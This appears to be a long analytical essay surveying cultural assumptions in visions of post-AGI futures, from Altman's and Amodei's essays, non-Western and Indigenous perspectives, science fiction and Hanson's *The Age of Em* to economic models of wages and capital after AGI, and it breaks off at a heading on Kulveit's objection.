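People rarely notice what everyone around them takes for granted, so the Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* recommends comparing visions from different places. An American might not notice that an essay on AI gives no role to a planning ministry until they read one that starts with the ministry's plan. The Program also warns that official texts favour what elites imagine. Such a comparison can show that an assumption is optional, but not that it is wrong.

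### Two essays by company leaders

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's is about ten times that length.

Barkett finds the same four moves in Amodei's and Altman's writing. Both distance themselves from hype, or at least admit to complications, and then make enormous predictions. Amodei is "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets, but predicts the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. They also present AGI as the next step in history. Altman, for example, moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age". They mention risks but don't change their forecasts to account for them. Finally, they don't discuss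 revenue or competitors, although the future they describe depends on what companies like theirs build.

Both essays present people in poorer countries as beneficiaries of AI. Amodei suggests that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade, and Altman wants as many people as possible to have access to AI. Barkett objects that people in poorer countries help to justify the project but have no say in what companies build, which risks are acceptable or what a good future would be. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the future the essays imagine than of their authorship, since both were written by American executives. On Barkett's reading, people in poorer countries receive benefits in that future but decide very little.

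Barkett argues that rival companies have good reasons to sound different, so the resemblance between Altman's and Amodei's essays must come partly from the position the two men share. But they are less independent than this argument requires. Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020, their companies are both based in San Francisco, and Altman's essay came out a few weeks before Amodei's. Barkett accepts that imitation may explain some of the resemblance. Comparing their essays with one by the head of a Chinese AI company, or by a scientist with no commercial interest in AI, would help separate the explanations.

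It is also hard for an author to avoid the charge of brushing risks aside, because even one who discusses them can be accused of doing so for show. Barkett proposes testing whether admitting a problem narrows the claims that follow. Amodei arguably passes this test in part, because he lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments, and settles on a tenfold acceleration of biology instead of a hundredfold one. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes optimistic numbers look calculated, though the text fits both readings.

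Amodei also says he wanted to avoid "uploaded minds, space exploration, or general cyberpunk vibes" because people take such visions less seriously. The fairly familiar future in his essay is therefore better evidence of what he thought readers would accept than of what he could imagine.

### Three American camps

Other Americans want very different futures. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development, and wants a global "off switch". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants technology and markets to grow with as little regulation as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants marginalised communities to benefit from technology, help design it and be free to refuse it.

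The three also disagree about who would hold power. Andreessen's heroes are "builders", meaning entrepreneurs and technologists. MIRI thinks power would eventually pass from governments and companies to the AI systems themselves. DAIR wants to move power from technology companies to the people their products affect, and to pay those people when they take part in research.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. But most warnings take this form, and an engineer who says that a bridge will collapse without repairs is not a fatalist. Talk of inevitability is also not unique to Silicon Valley. A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, found it in the AI policies of China, the United States, France and Germany.

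All three camps have roots in the United States, yet they disagree, so people with an American background don't necessarily support growth, start-ups or free markets.

### Defaults in well-known visions

The visions that get the most attention often assume that start-ups change the world, while governments help or get in the way. They also often assume that the individual is the natural user of AI. Andreessen calls markets "an inherently individualistic way to achieve superior collective outcomes", and Altman imagines each of us with a personal team of AI experts, though a village or a trade union could presumably have one too.

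The goal is usually abundance, meaning more of everything. "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," Andreessen writes. Someone who already has enough might prefer more time, quieter streets or a say in what gets built, and growth doesn't automatically provide these.

Politics in these visions tends to be American politics on a larger scale. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the victory that liberal democracy seemed to have won when the Soviet Union broke up. In India, 1991 was the year the government flew gold to London as security for emergency loans, and in Russia it was the start of years of economic collapse. Amodei does give a reason for thinking his values will spread, which is that ordinary moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "at least as a statistical tendency". Because he states this claim openly, readers can check it against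 history.

The cultural references are mostly to English-language works. Amodei takes his title from a poem by the American writer Richard Brautigan and illustrates his political argument with a novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. This matters more if the references are the source of his picture of a good society than if they only decorate the argument.

### The whiteness of AI images

Cave and Dihal (2020) argue in *The Whiteness of AI* that people mostly portray intelligent machines as White, in colour, ethnicity or both. They discuss humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images, films and television.

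In April 2020 Cave and Dihal searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence", using an anonymous browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. Some of the top images were abstract brains and circuits. Two showed human hands and two humanoid robots, and all four were white. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced many more white machines. In films, White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*. The only Hispanic robot Cave and Dihal could name from American film and television was Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, who has a White voice actor. They mention *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent series with more varied androids.

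Cave and Dihal suggest that Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and so gives White features to machines that have these qualities. They also suggest that White robot servants let people imagine a life of ease with no workers of colour in it. *The Jetsons*, with its robot maid and no African-American characters, fits this reading. White film-makers and engineers may also make machines that look like themselves, but Cave and Dihal think this can't be the whole explanation, because White authors have often given aliens other ethnic features. Ming the Merciless, the alien villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype.

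Fridges and earphones are also made of white plastic, however, and viewers may not see race in it. Cave and Dihal cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of White and Black people. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the matching race, and only 7% to 20% said that race did not apply. This shows that people can see race in a machine with a human skin tone, but not that they see it in a white plastic one. If nearly all the human leads in the films were White too, the whiteness of the machines might need no separate explanation. The aliens are evidence against this, but Cave and Dihal picked those examples to make their point, and they describe their method as interpretive.

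### Visions from China and Japan

Cave and Dihal later looked for alternatives in a collection they edited, *Imagining AI* (2024), whose 25 chapters cover visions of intelligent machines from around the world. The book came out of a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists DeepMind's ethics unit among the funders.

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, the Beijing-based scholar Bing Song tries to explain why AI causes less panic in China than in the West. Song points out that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above everything else. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so AI "could be just another form of super-being". The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, also treats constant change as normal. But Song reports plenty of disagreement. Many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines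 will surpass humans, and Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly could undermine family duties.

Big Think objects that early thinkers in these traditions often criticized machines. Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* describes debates from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), when tales of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds raised fears of destruction beyond human control. If the same traditions can support both calm and alarm, they don't explain well why people feel either.

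People in China's technology industry also disagree about AI. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) introduces ten studies, one of which compares Chinese internet entrepreneurs with workers in their industry. The entrepreneurs announced a new era built on AI, much as Andreessen might. The workers worried about their jobs, developed their own strategies for using AI, and mocked the big companies' claims.

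In Japan, one prominent vision of AI is as a companion. Anthropology News describes Palro, a robot that talks with elderly people, and Sony's robot dog aibo, whose name plays on the Japanese word for "partner". Engineers try to give such robots a sense of heart (*kokoro*). *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (White and Katsuno, 2022) examines how cultural assumptions about emotion become part of the software. A good companion may not make a lonely person richer or more productive, so this future could succeed without any of the growth Andreessen envisions.

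In another study that Schneider and Yu introduce, Diletta Fabiani found that from 2021 to 2024 the Japanese government described AI as inevitable and disruptive, as other governments do, but also as an answer to Japan's ageing and shrinking population. Fabiani concluded that the government was pushing AI more than the public was. Schneider and Yu nevertheless end with the generalization that Asian perspectives value relational ethics and social harmony, which does not fit well with the Chinese workers' jokes.

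### African and Indigenous visions

*Imagining AI* has four chapters on China but only two on sub-Saharan Africa, which has dozens of countries. In one, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane writes about the "algorithmic colonization" of the continent. A foreign company may see its software as development while the people who depend on it see a loss of control. In the other, Rachel Adams writes about the ogbanje, which in Igbo tradition is a spirit child who dies and is born again to the same mother. An ogbanje is a non-human being that lives in a family and was not built to do a job. A writer who started from the ogbanje would probably ask different questions about AI than one who started from a robot servant.

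In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) also want abundance, but they define it very differently from Andreessen. They mean leaving more for future generations than we take, sharing with the other beings around us, and accepting that we all have to sustain one another. More output could reduce abundance in this sense, for example if it used up a river.

In their Indigenous-led research programme, Lewis and colleagues also reject a common view that intelligence belongs to a single agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for instance, define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Lewis and colleagues object that an agent always enters existing relations with people, land and other creatures. They think engineers wrongly assume that users are individuals who put their own well-being first, and that culture is secondary. A system built on their principles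 might answer to a community and have obligations to animals and rivers as well as people.

These principles come from many nations and don't amount to a single Indigenous vision. *Indigenous AI* describes a residency that included Lakota, Native Hawaiian and Anishinaabe participants and had themes such as dreams as "coded intelligence". Lewis and colleagues set out how they want people to build AI, but they don't predict that anyone will build AGI this way.

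### Stories and pictures made by AI models

AI models have cultural defaults, which could affect anyone who uses them to imagine the future. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The stories mentioned local symbols but overwhelmingly shared one plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events.

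These stories are nearly the opposite of the Silicon Valley default. The typical hero organises a festival instead of founding a company, and not much changes. Cosy stories like these still show a bias toward the familiar. But Rettberg and Wigers used a small model from 2024, and their prompt asked for a story of a given nationality without mentioning the future.

Other studies have found more clearly Western defaults. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of AI output, reports that models tend by default to reflect the values of the United States and of English-speaking, Protestant European countries. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants asked an image model for pictures of children engaging with technology, and then specifically for African children. The model often placed children from rich Western countries in settings such as museums,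 but showed children from sub-Saharan Africa disproportionately in schools. In *I Recall the Past* (2025), people who wanted pictures of Chinese heritage tended to get Western-style buildings.

These defaults come partly from how the models learn. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) explains that a model represents words and images with similar meanings as points close together, and that training data determines which ones count as similar. If most pictures captioned "office of the future" show American offices, a model asked for such an office will probably produce an American one.

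None of these studies tested what a model writes about life after AGI. A direct test would give a model the same premise in Hindi, Swahili and English, and check whether the societies it describes differ in more than their food and place names.

### Which defaults could be forecasts

Most leading AI companies are in the United States or China, so a scenario in which a California company builds AGI could be right about where it starts. If so, American elections and court rulings would matter a great deal to people who can't vote in the United States. Today's AI companies also sell subscriptions to individuals, so a personal AI assistant is a sensible guess for the next few years.

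This defence gets weaker the further the imagined future extends. The World Wide Web, for example, began at a physics laboratory near Geneva, but very little about it is Swiss. The companies' location also can't justify leaving out China or treating it only as a rival. An author who relies on this defence ought to describe Chinese officials, engineers and workers in as much detail as American ones.

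The charge of bias toward the familiar doesn't apply to abundance, because abundance is a goal and not a prediction. Nor does a Western origin make the goal parochial. Many people in poor countries would presumably welcome cheap medicine and a higher income, regardless of who first promised them. To find out, researchers would have to ask them rather than rely on a close reading of Altman and Amodei.

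Another problem with reading for omissions is that every text omits nearly everything, and Altman had only 1,000 words. An omission is informative if comparable authors elsewhere usually include the missing thing, but Barkett does not make that comparison. Neither Barkett, nor Oldenburg and Papyshev, nor Cave and Dihal report having independent readers code the same material to check whether they agreed. Their examples show that particular assumptions exist, but not how common they are.

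### What a fair sample would look like

Whose visions of AI researchers should sample depends on what they want to learn. They would have to sample the world's population, most of which lives in Asia, to learn what humanity imagines. They would be right to concentrate on company leaders and governments if they want to know which visions influence what gets built. Critics go wrong when they study a few powerful authors and draw conclusions about how "the West" imagines AI.

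Researchers can avoid picking convenient texts by using a collection that somebody else has assembled. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2023 study by Onur Bakiner of 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act. The responses came only from people and organisations with the time and interest to submit them, but Bakiner did not have to decide which manifestos were typical.

Researchers could give the same premise about life after AGI to engineers, officials, novelists and care workers in a dozen countries, each in their own language. They would ask separately what each person could imagine, what they expected and what they wanted. Readers who didn't know where an answer came from would record whether it included companies, wages, elections or families. If answers varied more within countries than between them, "Western" would be a poor label for these default assumptions.

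Even then, the countries would not provide independent evidence, because people everywhere watch many of the same films. Many of the students in Budapest, for example, thought first of *Terminator*.

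## Unenhanced humans as the main characters of far futures

Films and novels set hundreds or thousands of years ahead are usually about people with ordinary human bodies and minds. Their ships can cross the galaxy, but the outcome still depends on a choice made by a captain, a senator or a farm boy.

A story set after superintelligence can follow unenhanced humans without being biased toward the familiar, just as a novel about a cook in Napoleon's army can be accurate about who ran the war. The story is biased if the author also has those humans make the important decisions without explaining why the machines would let them.

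### Four imagined futures

Isaac Asimov began his *Foundation* stories in the 1940s and set them many thousands of years from now, in a galaxy where humans are the only intelligent species. An empire is collapsing, and politicians, traders and generals decide what will replace it. Asimov left out aliens largely to avoid arguments with his editor, John W. Campbell, who wanted humans to prove superior to them. He later admitted that a galaxy with many intelligent species made more sense.

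In the 1980s Asimov connected these stories to his robot stories. *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) recounts how the combined history ends with a collective consciousness spanning the galaxy, which the characters accept as the natural goal of human history. But the decision to pursue this future is left to one man, Golan Trevize, who has a gift for making the right choice.

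*Star Trek*'s creators deliberately kept its setting familiar. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Boldly going to Houghton* (2013), a 1967 guide for the show's writers describes the starship *Enterprise*, with its crew of 430, as something familiar for the television audience and compares its size to that of a naval cruiser.

Humans have much less to do in Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people in which AIs called Minds run the ships and most of the artificial worlds. Banks (1994) writes in *A Few Notes on the Culture* that humans aboard a ship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Culture's humans aren't strictly unenhanced, since they live for up to four centuries and can switch off pain or change sex over about a year. But they look mostly human and are only somewhat cleverer than we are. Their institutions have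 changed far more than their bodies. The Culture has no money or laws, and if someone commits murder, a drone follows them for life to make sure they don't do it again.

In *Accelerando*, Charles Stross (2005) follows one family while far greater minds take the planets apart to build computers. In the last chapter, a boy with an "artificially preserved orthohuman upbringing" meets Aineko, a talking cat. A commenter who introduced himself as Stross explained the scene under *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that most of humanity is dead by chapter eight, and that the survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. Aineko, who narrates the whole book, is a superintelligent AI that looks like a pet because this makes humans easier to manipulate. The poster replied that he had missed or forgotten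 this, and many readers probably also think that some ordinary people survived.

### Ways to keep a readable character

If minds after the technological singularity are unknowable, as the novelist Vernor Vinge claimed, a writer can't portray them directly. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists ways around the problem, including one that Vinge used in *Marooned in Realtime*.

| Device | Example |
|---|---|
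| Follow animals that become intelligent | James White's "The Conspirators" (1954), with a cat and some rodents |
| Follow a person of low intelligence | Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) |
| Follow people who are immune to the change | Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) |
| Watch the change from outside | Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) |
| Set the story long afterwards | Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) |
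| Skip over the change in suspended time | Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) |
| Stop before it happens | David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) |
| Put an unusual character in a posthuman world | Masaki Yamada's *Ada* (1994), with a far-future version of the mathematician Ada Lovelace |

Most of these devices affect only the point of view. A few people in *Blood Music* are immune to the transformation, but their immunity doesn't stop it. Frank Herbert's *Dune* instead keeps its humans by changing the world, with a galactic society that banned AI long before the story begins. A forecaster who assumed such a ban would have to explain who enforces it, which a novelist can leave out.

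### Why authors might do this

Authors may be unable to picture any kind of mind but a human one. If so, their machines and aliens should think like people too, even in private notes that no reader will see. Banks's novel *Excession* offers some support. Its protagonists are machines, as Fetlińska points out in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, so Banks was willing to do without human heroes. But his Minds joke, take offence and plot against each other much as politicians do.

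Another possibility is that authors can imagine stranger minds but think readers need someone to identify with. If so, the strangest material should appear in the background. Banks mentions earlier ages when people lived mostly in cyberspace or changed themselves into many different forms, but sets his stories in a period when they have returned, "probably temporarily", to something more classical. In *Accelerando*, too, much of the strangest material comes in short news bulletins between scenes about the family.

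*Star Trek* provides more direct evidence that concern for the audience matters. According to Memory Alpha, a fan encyclopedia, the 1967 guide asked writers to find the mistake in a sample scene. The mistake was in the captain's behavior, not the science. He hugged a crew member while his ship was in danger, which no naval captain would do. Researchers could test the explanation by giving readers the same plot with either a human or a posthuman lead.

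Authors, like readers, need to identify with a character. When Roberts (2014) asked Banks why so many of his characters had suffered trauma, Banks answered that he had to imagine what would drive a person to extremes, and that it had to be someone he could identify with well enough to write convincingly. For Banks, at least, it may be hard to separate what readers can follow from what an author can imagine.

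Finally, authors may write humans as central because they hope humans will stay central. If this were the main reason, humans should lose their central role in futures that the author dislikes, as they do in *Accelerando*. Banks told Roberts that the Culture was the place "we might hope to get to", but its humans run very little, so he must have hoped for something other than human control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the Culture for this reason in *Amputation of Destiny*. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the witch while four children are "just along for the ride". He asks whether people wouldn't prefer to remain the main characters if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds. He would still like existing people to be enhanced, growing gradually into greater minds and then deciding what other minds to create.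 One reader replied that out of six billion people, somebody would want to do it immediately, and everyone else would be back in the same position.

### *The Age of Em*

Nonfiction about the future doesn't need a main character. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a world inhabited mainly by brain emulations, or "ems", which are working computer copies of particular human brains. In *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg suggests "science fiction without any characters" as one possible label for the book.

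Hanson assumes that within roughly a century people will be able to scan a brain and run the copy cheaply. The copy, called an em, has the memories and habits of the original person, but its owner can duplicate it, store it, or run it faster or slower. Hanson also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.

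Hanson keeps these assumptions fixed and uses standard economics, physics and psychology to predict one area of life after another. The predictions also have to fit together. When one answer seems clearly the most likely, he uses it. Otherwise he picks whatever is simplest to analyse, such as competitive markets with little regulation.

An employer that needs a million lawyers can train one em and copy it a million times, so wages fall until they roughly cover the cost of running an em. Employers copy only the best workers, so most ems descend from about a thousand people. All the copies of one person form a "clan" that looks after its members' money and politics. Many ems exist for a single task, and one might wake up rested, work for an hour and then end. Hanson thinks the em would regard this less as death than as an hour that its other copies won't remember.

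Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. If a person takes about a tenth of a second to react, such an em takes a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between places 15 kilometres apart. Ems who want to talk without noticeable delays therefore need hardware within about 15 kilometres of each other, which is one reason Hanson expects them to crowd into a few dense cities.

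Biological humans live far from these cities, mostly retired comfortably on their investments. The whole era may last only a year or two for them, but the ems, running at 1,000 times human speed, experience a millennium or two.

Hanson puts the chance of this exact scenario at well under one in a thousand, but he expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where the key assumptions hold and at least 10% of all futures. This is a sensible way to present such a detailed scenario, because the book can be useful even if many of its details are wrong.

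### Whether Hanson left out the wrong people

The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib (2016) that Hanson says almost nothing about biological humans. Hanson tells readers that the book is about their "descendants", a word that Caplan says nearly everyone takes to mean biological people. In a shorter Econlib post, Caplan argues that an author who was really neutral about whether ems are people would have given humans about half the book, rather than the 2% he estimates they got.

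But with a trillion ems and ten billion humans, humans would be about 1% of the population, so even 2% would be twice their share. Caplan's figure of half makes sense only if ems might not count as people, and he doubts that simulations would be conscious. The disagreement is mostly about whose lives matter, so better forecasting wouldn't settle it.

Caplan also denies that the humans in the book are marginal. They own most of the wealth, and he thinks ems would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

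Other critics think the book's world is too familiar. Its ems live in a market economy and have jobs, bosses, friends, lovers and religions. *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, finds it too conservative to deal with later eras in which more unusual minds may dominate.

Hanson can answer that familiar minds follow from his premise, since nobody in his scenario knows how to build any other kind. But Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, argues that even the limited tweaks Hanson allows would change ems a great deal. Existing drugs reduce sexual desire and sharpen concentration, and employers could apply much stronger versions to software without worrying about side effects on the body. They might also control their workers' sense of reward directly. Alexander sees ems as an early step toward an economy of algorithms that trade only with each other, with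 no humans left to buy anything.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander seems to value leisure so highly that he can't see people who are absorbed in their work as human. This is a fair point about ems who choose to work hard, but a weak one about ems whose employers have removed their ability to think about anything else.

The choice of premise also adds to the familiarity. Sandberg's review notes that Hanson finds a world of ems somewhat easier to predict than one with AI designed from scratch, because we know a lot about human brains. That is a good reason to study ems, but it isn't evidence that they will come first. Alexander pointed out in 2016 that engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. AI has since developed in this way, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

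Hanson's own preferences may also have shaped the scenario. He expects competition to push ems towards more efficient institutions, including prediction markets, which, as Alexander notes, Hanson had been promoting for decades.

### How copying could make humans a minority

The human population took 48 years to double from four billion to eight billion. A computer can copy a program in minutes, so the number of digital minds could grow as fast as people or machines could build hardware for them. An initial population of N digital minds would need log₂(H/N) doublings to match a population of H humans.

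The fictional company in *AI 2027* runs 300,000 copies of its best AI. After 15 doublings there would be 9.8 billion copies, compared with about 8.3 billion people today. After 22 doublings there would be 1.26 trillion, and about one mind in 150 would be human. Those 22 doublings would take 22 years at one a year, or less than two years at one a month, the growth rate Hanson assumes for the em economy.

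Speed matters as well as numbers. At 1,000 times human speed, 8.3 million minds would do as much thinking in a year as everyone alive.

Growth like this would eventually run into limits. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a trillion digital minds that used as much would need 20 trillion watts, roughly humanity's entire energy consumption today. Hanson expects some em hardware to use much less than a brain, but current AI chips use far more. It is also unclear whether a million copies of a program that feels nothing should count as a population, even though they would be a large workforce.

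*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, considers what such numbers would mean for politics. If every mind had a vote, for example, a party could win an election by copying its supporters. In a 2025 survey of 67 experts by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, the median estimate was a 50% chance that computers capable of conscious experience would exist by 2050. If these experts are right, a picture of the year 2200 that includes only biological people could leave out most of its inhabitants.

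Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is mainly about humans and what would give their lives a purpose in a "solved world" where machines do everything better. It is written as a week of university lectures attended by students. But Bostrom also supposes that people could reshape their bodies and minds almost at will, so the humans in it need not stay unenhanced. One story in the book is about a portable heater that inherits an industrialist's fortune.

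### Reasons to expect humans at the centre

A vision written for human readers may rightly concentrate on what happens to humans, just as a history of Belgium can be mostly about Belgians. Someone who asks what AGI will mean for their grandchildren wants to read mostly about people rather than software. But this focus doesn't justify assuming that humans make the decisions.

Being outnumbered doesn't by itself mean losing control. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one, but people are in charge because people are more intelligent. After superintelligence, machines would have that advantage.

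The law could protect people instead. Governments might limit copying, or reserve votes and property for biological humans. In the later *Star Trek* series, the Federation bans most genetic enhancement, which helps explain why its officers are still so recognisable. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could restrict the copying of ems, but only with extensive surveillance. He hopes ems would respect human property anyway, for much the same reasons that workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings. Everyone relies on the same legal system, and ems would expect to retire too.

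Caplan replies that ems would have far more time to change their minds. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40% per human year. That figure assumes about 100 generations per human year. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years to a generation, there would be only 40, and the chance would be 18%. That is still high, and a law would have to survive 10,000 years of em politics to last ten human years.

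Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans may not need a large share of the economy. If digital minds made it vastly richer, 0.01% of it could still give every human great wealth. Even so, those humans would probably be in much the same position as passengers on one of Banks's ships.

Successful alignment, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, would make humans' position more secure because the machines would not try to take over. People could then keep making the important decisions, however many machines there were. This is harder to see with ems, because they would inherit human ambitions and resentments along with human skills. Caplan expects humans to stay in charge if the machines are "psychologically robot-like", but thinks ems with human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met.

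## Economic arguments about money, wages, firms and states after AGI

The retired humans in *The Age of Em* live on their investments, which works only as long as somebody enforces their claims. Economists who write about AGI usually assume that somebody will. But they state many of their premises, so readers can tell more easily than with a novel which present-day features of the imagined world follow from the argument and which the author has kept without argument.

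### How wages come to depend on the price of computing

Restrepo assumes some finite amount of computing can do each kind of work people do, with computers controlling machines where the work is physical. Matching a good therapist, for example, might take so much computing that nobody bothers. Restrepo also assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if no more of it is done. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and literature as examples, and thinks academic economics may be one too.

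Suppose only people worked on one bottleneck, such as repairing power lines. Machines would produce more of everything else each year, while the number of human repairers stayed about the same. Repairs would become scarcer relative to other things, and their price would keep rising. Eventually the price would exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the repairs, however high that cost was, and somebody would pay for the computing. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so machines would end up doing at least part of the work in each one.

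After that, a worker is worth as much as the computing that could replace them. If replacing a worker takes c units of computing, hiring that worker frees c units for use elsewhere. If each unit adds A to the economy's output, the wage is

W = A · c.

Workers do best by moving to whichever of their tasks would take a machine the most computing. People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than it would cost to have a machine do it, because employers would otherwise switch to machines.

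The labour share then has an upper limit. If H is the computing it would take to replace every worker and Q is all the computing that exists,

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H).

Q keeps growing and H doesn't, so the labour share tends to zero.

### What an hour of work would be worth

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and AI needs ten chips to keep up with a bookkeeper. An hour of machine bookkeeping then costs $20. No employer will pay a human bookkeeper more than that, and if bookkeepers charged much less, employers would hire them instead of renting chips, which would push their pay back up to $20.

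Ten of these chips perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, the low end of the estimates Restrepo cites for a human brain. Matching the high end, 10¹⁸, would take 1,000 chips and put the wage at $2,000 an hour. In a rough calculation, Cunningham counts one leading AI chip as one worker, which would put the wage at about $2 an hour. Until we know how much computing workers' jobs require, we can therefore infer very little from the model about whether they would be rich or poor.

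The rent would also rise above $2. If a single chip could do the work of a bookkeeper who earns $40 an hour, its owner could charge nearly $40 until manufacturers built enough chips to bring the price down. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually when computing is scarce in this way. If chips are plentiful, a worker's pay drops at once when AI suddenly learns the last task that only that kind of worker could do.

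The labour share could take decades to collapse. If there are ten billion workers and replacing each one takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, replacing them all takes 10²⁶. Labour could then earn at most 50% of income once the world's computing power reached 10²⁶, and at most 1% once it reached 10²⁸. Restrepo puts the present figure at about 10²¹. At the pace of 1980 to 2007, when computing power grew a thousandfold, the 50% mark would be 45 years away and the 1% mark 18 years after that. Growth has been faster since, but a writer who shows people living on wages 20 years after AGI isn't contradicting the model.

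Workers can still earn a good income when wages are a shrinking share of a growing economy. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. But the proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and electricity, its workers have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both, so this competition may be a small problem, but it is the main way wages could fall too low to live on.

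### What Restrepo leaves in place

If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world Restrepo describes, "we would not be missed." Few changes to the labour market could be larger, yet the model still has competitive markets, a price for computing and owners who collect the income. The owners are presumably human, since Restrepo discusses sharing the income through universal payments or treating computing as a public resource. People's preferences still help determine which work is valuable.

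Leaving these things in place does not undermine the main result. If AI systems owned the computing, the labour share would still fall to zero for the same reason. But Restrepo also concludes that society would become richer, and that conclusion would then need a new argument, because the AI systems might keep the income.

### Why money and capital might persist

The economist Anton Korinek points out that even very cheap things have prices, which is a reason to doubt the prediction that money will disappear if AGI makes everything abundant. Living standards in advanced countries are about 20 times what they were before the Industrial Revolution. Someone from 1800 might have called that the end of scarcity, but people still compare their incomes with what things cost.

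Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024) that many separate buyers and sellers learn from prices what things are worth to others, so money would lose its use only if a single AI system planned the whole economy. Laine uses "capital" for both money and the factories, data centres and software that money can buy.

Laine also expects money to become more powerful, because AGI would make talent easier to buy. Money is surprisingly bad at this today. The Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Rich people often can't recognise the best engineer, and the best engineer may not want to work for them. After AGI, anyone with enough money could run another copy of the best AI engineer, which would have no vision of its own to pursue. People with ability but no capital would then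 find it much harder to overtake those who start with capital. A modified version of the essay became part of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025).

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They say that in the past, saving by the rich also helped workers. A workshop with ten hammers and two carpenters gains little from another hammer but a great deal from another carpenter, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. If robots can swing the hammers, each new robot is still useful without any more people, so the return on capital stays high and nothing pushes wages up.

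After AGI, income inequality could grow beyond any level on record. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, American incomes would become as unequal as American wealth, with a coefficient of 0.75. The highest recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

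Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments, such as private AI companies. If two families started with equal fortunes and reinvested everything, one earning 20% a year and the other 15%, the first would be more than eight times as rich after 50 years. Trammell and Patel think only high taxes on large fortunes, coordinated between countries, could keep the gap from widening.

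Laine, like Trammell and Patel, explains why capital would become more important after AGI and describes a society very unlike ours, so familiarity alone doesn't account for the capitalism in either essay. But both arguments depend on ownership surviving, which the essays explain much less fully.

### Kulveit's objection

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026), Jan Kulveit points out what several basic economic concepts depend on.

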